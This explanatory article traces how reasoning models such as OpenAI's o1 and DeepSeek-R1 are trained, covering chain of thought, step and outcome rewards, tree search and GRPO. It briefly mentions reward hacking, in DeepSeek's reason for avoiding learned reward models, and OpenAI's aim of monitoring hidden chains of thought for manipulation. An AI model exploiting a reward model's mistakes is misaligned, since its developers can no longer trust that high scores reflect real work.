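# DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of reasoning-model training

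## Reasoning models and how they are trained

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, one trained to write out its working at length before it answers a question. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced a model of this kind four months earlier but had not disclosed how it was trained. DeepSeek published its method in a paper and also released the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained network, so anyone with enough hardware could run or alter the model. The core of the method is to give the model problems with known answers and reward it when it gets them right. Academic groups and other companies soon trained similar models, and people began to argue over what the episode had revealed, how little the method really cost, and how much of it was DeepSeek's own.

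### Base models and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers start with a network with random weights, have it predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

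A base model has learned a great deal, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce the answer, or it may produce more questions, as if the page were an exam paper. Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model is trained, and it makes the model usable. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting what text a model has trained on, defines SFT as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token objective used for the base model, so the model learns to imitate the responses.

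*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the making of a model with 32 billion weights at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and code as well as its models. The work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), roughly 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. That comes to about 1.4 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), which the paper estimates cost $2.75 million at $2 each. The estimate covers applying a recipe the team had already settled on, but not research that might have lengthened the timetable. Any training cost that a developer quotes as a single figure may also leave out such research.

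### Chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a Google study that involved no training. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a similar question with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the prompt also included a few lines of working, the model wrote its own working, 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, and reached the right answer. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, including eight worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the largest models' scores.

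Wei and colleagues tested two explanations for why written working helps. To check whether the extra tokens help only by adding computation, they had a model print a row of dots in place of the working, and it did about as well as with no working at all. To check whether the working only helps the model recall relevant knowledge, they had it write the working after the answer, and that did no better. So the model has to write real steps before it answers. The technique helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical working that made their scores worse.

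A chain of thought also makes it useful to ask the same question many times. Sampling involves chance, so a model can reach its answer by a different route on each attempt. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 responses to each problem, discarded the working and kept the most common final answer. For sampled answers a₁ to aₘ, this majority vote returns the value a that maximises Σ 1[aᵢ = a], the number of matching answers. It raised the GSM8K score of Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct routes agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits arithmetic much better than essays, and it multiplies the computation for each question by the number of samples.

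### Imitation and reward

These methods leave the model's weights unchanged. The next step is to train a model to produce good reasoning steps without worked examples in the prompt, and SFT is the natural method to try first. But somebody has to write the solutions it trains on, and Wei and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that a large set of good ones is expensive to produce.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. It can require very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. But according to the survey, distillation cannot directly improve the best models, because it depends on a teacher that already has the abilities being taught.

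Reinforcement learning needs no written solutions. It needs problems, and a way to score attempts at them. One round goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem, for instance the one about the apples, and samples several complete responses. Each of these is a rollout.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the stored answer, 9. A match earns a reward of 1, anything else 0.
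3. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens in the better-scoring rollouts become more probable and those in the worse ones less so. (GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, is one way of calculating the change.)
4. The slightly altered model goes on to the next problems.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever habits of working tend to end in correct answers, including habits that no human wrote down as an example. It works only on problems that the model already solves some of the time. If the model's attempts at a problem all fail or all succeed, none is better than the others, so the training has no basis for favoring one over another. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the Olmo 3 models, reports that their developers discarded problems the model solved too often. Because the model must already be able to solve some of the problems,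 the result depends heavily on what the base model could do beforehand.

The same study divides the computing work between a generator, which writes rollouts, and a trainer, which updates the weights. It finds that the generator takes most of the time and energy. Generation is slow because a model writes its tokens one after another, and a reasoning model writes many of them.

Before 2024, developers were already using reinforcement learning to make chatbots agreeable, with a reward that came from a second model trained to predict which responses people would prefer. For problems with checkable answers, a fixed rule replaces this learned reward model, according to *OLMo-Detect*. A learned model can give a high reward to a response that merely looks good, which is much less likely when the rule compares two integers. Papers generally call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable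 rewards (RLVR), or reasoning RL when the aim is to make a model better at solving problems. By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The reward in step 2 is an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final answer. The rollout "23 − 20 = 4, and 4 + 6 = 10" earns 0 because its final answer is wrong. A process reward scores each step separately, so it would mark the subtraction as wrong and the addition as correct.

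The process reward carries more information than the outcome reward, which can be wrong in two ways. It can reward bad working that happens to reach the right answer, and it can give nothing for good working with one slip in it. Wei and colleagues read 50 responses in which a Google model had reached the right answer, and the working was sound in all but two. Of 50 responses with a wrong answer, 46% had working that was almost correct, with a flaw such as an arithmetic slip or a missing step. The sample is small and comes from a 2022 model working on easy problems, but it suggests that a right answer is decent evidence of right working, and that the outcome reward loses information mostly when the answer is wrong. Scoring steps is expensive because it takes either people to mark them or a model trained to do so in their place (a process reward model). When OpenAI made its announcement, researchers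 were still studying whether the extra information justified the expense.

### OpenAI's announcement of o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI presented a model called o1. The main result it showed was on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that has since become a standard test for reasoning models. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets the exam for students who have done very well in an earlier round. They have three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it and a blind guess almost never succeeds. The test is small, though. There are two papers a year, which the MAA's *2024 American Invitational Mathematics Exam (AIME) I & II* describes as different questions of equal difficulty, and even with both combined, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

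Scores on it come in more than one kind. Pass@1 is the average share of problems that a single response solves. A majority vote over many responses nearly always gives a higher number, and a reader who compares one developer's vote with another's pass@1 will be misled. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives both for the 2024 AIME, alongside GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time:

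| Model | Pass@1 | Majority vote over 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

(The main text of the announcement has GPT-4o at 12%, which matches neither figure.) Even with voting across 64 attempts, GPT-4o scored far below a single attempt by o1, so the training had changed what the model could reliably do. The table also shows that the well-known 74% score was for the full o1, which was not released until December. The model customers could use on the day of the announcement was o1-preview, which scored 44.6%.

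Two charts probably mattered more to other developers than any single score. One plotted o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against the computing used for its reinforcement learning, and the other against the computing used to work through the problems at test time. Accuracy rose with both, though the computing axis is logarithmic, so each further gain required a larger increase in computing. Developers had mostly improved their models by making them larger and training them on more text, and the charts showed two further ways to use computing to raise accuracy. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this approach differed substantially from those on pre-training, but did not say what they were.

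OpenAI's announcement said very little about the method. It said that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught o1 to use its chain of thought in a "highly data-efficient" process, and that o1 had learned to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. It did not say whether the reward went to final answers or to steps, which algorithm updated the weights, what the problems were, or whether o1 searched over partial solutions before it answered. OpenAI got a third AIME result, 93%, by drawing 1,000 responses per problem and ranking them with "a learned scoring function", but the announcement did not indicate whether this function was also used to train o1. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles and had tested the new models on it, reasonably interpreted o1 as applying the old chain-of-thought idea in training as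 well as when answering, though this interpretation did not supply the details a competitor would need.

OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought, which might have given more away, and showed users a model-written summary instead. Its main argument was safety. It hoped one day to monitor the chain of thought for signs of, for example, manipulation. For that purpose it could not train the chain of thought to comply with company policy, and it did not want to show customers the result. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". OpenAI did not elaborate on the latter, but it is easy to understand, because other developers could have distilled o1 by training their own models on a few thousand of its raw chains of thought.

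By the autumn of 2024, other laboratories knew that a model like o1 could be built, roughly how much its training improved performance, and that the training involved reinforcement learning. They did not know how complicated the method was. If o1 relied on trained judges for every step and a search through partial solutions, catching up might take years, and OpenAI could protect a real lead by keeping the details secret. But it was also possible that rewarding correct answers was enough, given a good base model and sufficient computing power, in which case the announcement had already revealed most of the method.

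## 2022 to 2024: rewarding each step and searching over solutions

Many researchers expected progress in reasoning to come from rewarding each step and searching over solutions. An outcome reward does not distinguish a response that went wrong in its first line from one that went wrong in its last, so training a second model to score individual steps seemed natural. Those scores could also guide a search, so that the model dropped a bad line of working early and used its compute on others. By the time o1 appeared, two years of experiments supported this expectation, several of them by OpenAI and DeepSeek.

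### Marking the steps by hand

In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind compared the two kinds of reward in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a model with 70 billion weights on GSM8K and measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

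The study's purest outcome method was STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which other researchers had proposed earlier that year. The model writes many solutions to each problem, a program keeps those with the right final answer, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. The method at the other extreme was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

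Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned from automatically checked answers to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. They trained the process reward model (PRM) on 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first serious mistake. At test time, the model generated 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or one of the reward models was used to select among them.

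| Training | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| STaR | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, STaR came within about a point of SFT on final answers, although it needed only the few tokens of each problem's answer, while SFT needed hundreds of tokens per problem. STaR's reasoning was worse. In one response about a man who changes his face mask, the model reached the correct total of 12 after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

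Although the ORM was trained only on whether answers were right, its scores for individual steps matched the step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. That would explain why the cheaper ORM reduced reasoning errors almost as much as the reward model trained on step labels. The small differences near the bottom of the table mean little because the annotators often disagreed. STaR's 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a step, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

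On grade-school problems, step labels improved the reasoning but did very little for the answers. OpenAI tried again with harder problems and far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used MATH, a collection of competition problems, and solutions generated by a version of GPT-4. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first wrong one. OpenAI released the resulting 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions as PRM800K. The labellers mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so the labels were likely to be useful for training it.

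The test was best-of-N. A fixed model wrote N solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, the judge picked one, and a program checked its answer. The PRM's score for a whole solution was the product of its probabilities that each step was correct, so a single doubtful step could sink it: four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.3 give about 0.24. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the results were:

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
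|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The PRM's lead widened as N grew. However, the two models were trained on different data, and the ORM's training set was about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, with the large PRM supplying the labels instead of humans. Training on step labels again gave better results. The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent science, calculus and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9% to the ORM's 63.8%.

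This was good evidence that PRMs can select solutions, but much weaker evidence that they would work in training, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions. Supplying a reward is harder than choosing among ordinary solutions, because training can push the model towards text that the PRM overrates.

### Labelling the steps automatically

Hand labels were also too expensive for most groups. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at DeepSeek, avoided them in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. A program can estimate this by having a second model, the completer, finish the solution several times from that point.

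The right answer to the cafeteria problem is 9. Suppose a solution begins "23 − 20 = 3", and four continuations from there end in 9, 9, 9 and 17. The soft estimate of the step's quality is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, which is 3/4. The hard estimate is 1 if any continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise, so here it is 1. Suppose another solution begins "23 − 20 = 4". Three continuations carry the mistake through and end in 10, but the fourth redoes the subtraction and gets 9. The soft estimate is a reasonable 1/4, but the hard estimate is still 1, so the hard method labels a false statement as a good step.

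False positives like this did occur. When the researchers marked 160 steps by hand, the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations, and accuracy fell as they added more. They trained their PRM on hard labels anyway, because hard labels fitted a standard training pipeline and soft labels gave no clear improvement. The automatic method produced a dataset four times the size of PRM800K, but it took a lot of computing because every step of every solution needed its own set of continuations.

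Unlike the OpenAI team, the *Math-Shepherd* researchers also used their judge as a reward. They began with Mistral-7B, a small open model, after SFT on mathematics:

| Training after SFT | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with an ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards added about two points over a learned outcome reward, but most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Before this training, the PRM picked better solutions to MATH problems than a majority vote did (37.3% against 35.1%), but afterwards the majority vote did better (42.3% against 41.1%). The researchers thought the model had improved beyond what the PRM could judge well, in which case longer training would require repeatedly retraining the PRM too.

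DeepSeek took up the method in *DeepSeekMath*, the February 2024 paper that introduced GRPO. It compared the two forms of supervision on a model with 1.3 billion weights. With outcome supervision, every token in a rollout received the same credit, based on one score for the whole rollout. With process supervision, a PRM scored each step, and a token's credit was the sum of the scores from that point to the end. The paper's plot of accuracy during training shows higher accuracy with process supervision on both benchmarks.

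DeepSeek's researchers thus had evidence favouring step rewards eleven months before R1, but the step and outcome scores both came from learned models. The paper's only online method that checked answers with a rule was a relative of STaR, which trained on correct responses and ignored incorrect ones. It performed worse than GRPO with a learned outcome reward, and it is impossible to tell whether the rule or the missing penalty was responsible. The paper did not test GRPO with a rule-based reward, the combination DeepSeek later used for R1. For future work, *DeepSeekMath* proposed better PRMs and sampling guided by tree search. It also noted that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were reportedly wrong, despite careful labelling.

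### How tree search works on text

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) attracted wide attention through AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as *SEER* (2025), a paper on models that write code, recounts. For a language model, the position on the board becomes a partial solution, and a move becomes the next step of reasoning. Each node of the tree holds the question and the steps written so far, and the root holds the question alone. The search then repeats four operations:

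1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node s it takes the step a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)). Here Q is the average value found beyond that step so far, π is the probability the model gives to the step, and N counts visits to the node or the step. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried.
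2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the tree, the model writes several possible next steps, and each becomes a new node.
3. **Evaluation.** The model completes the solution M times from a new node. The node's value is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, which is the same quantity as Math-Shepherd's soft estimate. A trained network can supply the value instead.
4. **Backing up.** The program passes the result back along the path to the root, updating the count and the average at each node.

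*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula in this form. In the cafeteria problem, suppose the search is choosing between two sensible first steps, "23 − 20 = 3" and "23 + 6 = 29". It has visited the root 16 times, taking the subtraction 15 times with an average value of 0.7 and the addition once with a value of 0.5. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and c is 1. The subtraction scores 0.7 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.85, and the addition scores 0.5 + 0.4 × 4/2 = 1.3. The search tries the addition next, despite its lower average, because one visit is too few to rule it out.

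In training, where the correct answers are known, developers could use the best paths in such a tree as examples for SFT and the node values as labels for a PRM. They could also run the search when the finished model answers a new question, but there is then no known answer to check completions against, so the search needs a trained model, such as a PRM, to evaluate them. This is why PRMs and MCTS so often appeared in the same proposals.

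Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) could be slow and expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, from January 2025, describes running it on a single mathematics problem that OpenAI had used to present o1. One tree used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and took up to half an hour. The search also kept abandoning promising lines of working, even some with an estimated value of 1.0, meaning every sampled completion had succeeded. The paper attributes this to the exploration term in the selection formula. Because of the time and expense, the researchers did little tuning and switched to a simpler search that expands the most promising node first.

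### Attempts to rebuild o1

When OpenAI announced o1 without explaining how it worked, PRMs and tree search were reasonable guesses. The company had published the best-known work on PRMs sixteen months earlier, and its announcement mentioned a "learned scoring function" for ranking responses. In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning* laid out a roadmap for reproducing o1 with four components: a model that already has basic reasoning habits, a reward, a search procedure and a way to learn from what the search finds. Other projects had already begun. *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs using Reinforced Learning* (2025) lists OpenR, which was inspired by o1 and relied on PRMs, and STILL-1, which used an ORM to guide a tree search.

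One academic team published its progress as it went. *O1 Replication Journey* (October 2024) observed that normal training solutions contain no mistakes, so a model that imitates them gets no examples of how to recover from one. The team built trees of partial solutions and turned them into single texts that follow a wrong branch, identify the error, go back and finish correctly. GPT-4 helped write the connecting passages. A model trained on 327 such examples beat ordinary SFT by more than 8% on MATH. This suggests that wrong turns are useful in training examples, but the comparison was with another small fine-tuning run, so the model may still have been far from matching o1.

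The team's next report, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (November 2024), presents distillation from OpenAI's own models as a cheaper and more reliable source of long reasoning than tree search. OpenAI showed only summaries of the chain of thought, so the team asked o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, to expand them. A 72-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, trained on the results, scored higher than o1-preview on AIME. *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that o1-mini also beats o1-preview on that exam, so the Qwen model had not surpassed the model it learned from. The experiment did not reveal how OpenAI had trained o1-mini, but it showed that a model could learn much of this behaviour by imitation alone, without search or step rewards.

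*Marco-o1* (2024), also from November, combined SFT on chains of thought with MCTS. It tried searching over whole steps and over shorter fragments of a step, and reported better results on grade-school mathematics and translating slang. It described its reward signal as noisy and outlined plans to add ORMs and PRMs to make the search less random.

Microsoft's *rStar-Math*, published on 8 January 2025, reported the best result for the combined approach. The team used MCTS to generate solutions, ran code to check individual steps, trained a small model to judge steps, and repeated the whole process for four rounds. With search at test time, the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights rose from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, and the model solved an average of 8 of the 15 AIME problems. These scores from such a small model made search look like a serious route to o1, although the model was specialised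 for mathematics and needed search to reach them.

### Signs that a simple reward might be enough

There had been hints in the other direction since 2022. In the original STaR work, a model with 6 billion weights got 89.3% of GSM8K problems wrong. Uesato and colleagues applied the same method to their 70-billion-weight model, and its error rate with one answer per problem fell from 54.3% to 36.4%. They attributed the difference from the original result to the better base model. A method that did poorly on a weak model could therefore work tolerably well on a stronger one, and base models improved a great deal over the next two years. The same experiments gave little reason to prefer a PRM for training. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the ORM got 31.2% of single answers wrong and the one trained with the PRM got 34.4% wrong, though the PRM itself was trained on few human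 labels.

In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe that gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards its name. In the last stage of the recipe, a program replaced the learned judge. It checked the model's mathematical answers and whether the model had followed simple instructions, such as a limit on length. This raised scores on GSM8K and MATH by a few points at most. The models had already been through SFT and a round of preference training, in which an AI judge had rated most of the responses. The institute kept the models' responses short by o1's standards. Tulu 3 showed that checking only the answer could improve a modern chatbot, but the gains were far too small to suggest that the same check could produce a model like o1.

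## January 2025: how DeepSeek-R1 was trained

DeepSeek used a program to grade final answers, much like the one used for Tulu 3, but achieved far larger gains. It started from a stronger base model, let responses grow to tens of thousands of tokens and kept training for thousands of steps. It posted a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the day of the release and later replaced it with a much fuller version. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The later texts give training settings and intermediate results that the January paper left out.

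The paper describes two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised examples first, which tested whether a simple reward could be enough. DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for users, went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning. Both began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for any one token. Its 14.8 trillion tokens of training text included much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues think the base model had therefore seen many worked solutions and could already write plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

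### Scoring each rollout against its group

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath*, where learned models supplied the rewards. A reward of 1 means little by itself, because almost every rollout earns it on an easy problem and few do on a hard one. GRPO therefore samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares each one's reward with the others'.

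For a question q, call the rollouts o₁ to o_G and their rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

DeepSeek used groups of 16 rollouts. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the correct rollouts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

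GRPO then changes the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD ]

- ρᵢ is the probability that the current model would write rollout oᵢ, divided by the probability under the slightly older model that actually wrote it. It starts at 1 and moves as the weights change. Raising it increases J when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative.
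- The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Together with the minimum, it removes any benefit from pushing a rollout's probability further than that in the favoured direction. If ε were 0.2, for instance, a correct rollout with an advantage of 1.73 could contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73, about 2.08, to the sum.
- D measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy. If x is the probability of the rollout under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one, D is x − log x − 1. This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.
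- β sets how much that distance counts. DeepSeek made it very small, 0.001.

DeepSeek needed the ratio because it generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512 and updated the weights after each batch. By the later batches, the model differed from the version that had generated the rollouts. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained sudden changes but the model could still move far from the base model over time.

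Developers had mostly used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for this kind of training. PPO calculates advantages using a value model, a second network that reads a partial response and predicts the reward to come. This network is usually about as large as the main model and must also be trained. Training a network takes several times as much memory as running it, because the hardware must store a gradient and some running averages for every weight as well as the weight itself. With PPO, DeepSeek would probably have had to train a second network of around 671 billion weights. GRPO uses the average of 16 rewards instead of a value model.

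Guo and colleagues give two further reasons for dropping the value model, both concerning long responses. A reasoning model often retracts what it has written, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response. PPO also usually applies its distance penalty to each token, which may discourage long responses.

DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on the MATH benchmark, using a 16-billion-weight model. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on the value model's predictions. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of 0.95, but came close to matching it at 1.0, where it relies on those predictions least. So GRPO saved memory and tuning, but I don't think the experiment shows that it can teach a model things PPO cannot.

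### R1-Zero

DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The prompt included no advice on how to reason, because DeepSeek wanted to see what the reward alone would produce. DeepSeek determined the accuracy reward by checking the final answer or, for programming problems, by running the code against test cases. The model received a second reward for keeping its reasoning inside the tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because in long training runs a model may learn to exploit their mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

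According to the revised paper, DeepSeek collected 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 competitive programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles for reinforcement learning, along with 8,000 bugs to fix in real software. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check them. The science questions were all multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a random guess earned the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time, which made them a noisier training signal than the mathematics problems.

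Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Over the run, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of that rise came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled its 32,768-token cap on responses and both accuracy and response length jumped. A likely reason is that a rollout cut off before its answer gets no reward, so the old cap had been penalising the longest attempts even when they were going well.

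The starting score of 15.6% makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was, because a base model is bad at answering questions in the required form and any decent post-training would have produced some of the gain. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chatbot built on the same base model, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero still scored nearly twice as high, without being shown any worked solutions after pre-training.

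The January text gives a lower final score, 71.0%, which many early accounts of R1-Zero repeat, and 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 responses. R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 73.3% in the January version to 75.8% in the later one, but its scores on a 500-problem selection from MATH and on the programming test LiveCodeBench are the same in both. DeepSeek may simply have rerun some of the tests, since switching to a later copy of the model throughout would probably have changed all four scores.

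The gains were largest on hard problems. On the three easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

### Longer responses and the "aha moment"

As accuracy rose, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Long attempts that checked their own work presumably reached the right answer more often, so training made them more common.

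The January paper included a now-famous example from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After some algebra, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to rethink its approach, and as an aha moment for the researchers too.

One response cannot show when a habit appeared or how common it was. The revised paper also reports counts of words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", from a list drawn up by three people. The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

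The word counts are better evidence than the anecdote, but they are still rough. The list includes "but" and "however", which often appear in text that contains no reflection. Responses were also getting much longer, so the count would have risen even if the model reflected no more often per page. And the late surge in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length cap. The counts still support the modest claim that R1-Zero wrote far more checking and backtracking by the end of training than at the start, although it was not directly rewarded for either.

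R1-Zero was not pleasant to use. It switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, probably because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text and because the reward did not depend on which language it used. The reasoning was hard to read, and only the bare answer followed it. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about things like length and format, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

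### The trials that failed

DeepSeek first tried this training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses got longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and their answers did not become more accurate. The method began to work when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion weights. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on that model's capacity, and advises other researchers to use large ones.

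A model that starts out weak may fail to learn under GRPO partly because too few of its groups of rollouts contain a correct answer. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, about 93% of its groups of 16 will contain at least one correct rollout. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, only about 15% will, and the computing spent on the other groups is wasted. This is only a plausible part of the explanation, because the paper attributes the failure to repetition and does not report how often the small models succeeded.

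Size cannot be the only factor, because the revised paper also describes a 7-billion-weight model that did improve, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 7.9%. On the 2025 exam the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Alibaba had released Qwen2-Math in August 2024, before o1 existed, so the model could not have learned long reasoning from o1's outputs. The result is far below R1-Zero's, but it suggests that a base model's earlier training in the subject matters as well as its size.

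### From R1-Zero to R1

To make a model people would want to use, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages.

1. Cold start. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable chains of thought. To make them, it sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a tidy format. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in imitation of them, and people checked the results.
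2. First reinforcement learning stage. This repeated R1-Zero's training with an added reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek sampled many responses from the model produced by stage 2 and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Where no rule could mark an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference answer. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, and trained the base model on the whole set.
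4. Second reinforcement learning stage. Reasoning problems kept their rule-based rewards. For general requests, learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

The paper calls the models from the first three stages Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. AIME scores here are pass@1. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems from recent contests. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's response to a fixed baseline model's.

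| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (hard problems) | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 17.1% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0% | 23.2% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning stage | 74.0% | 30.4% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | 800,000 supervised samples | 78.1% | 33.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
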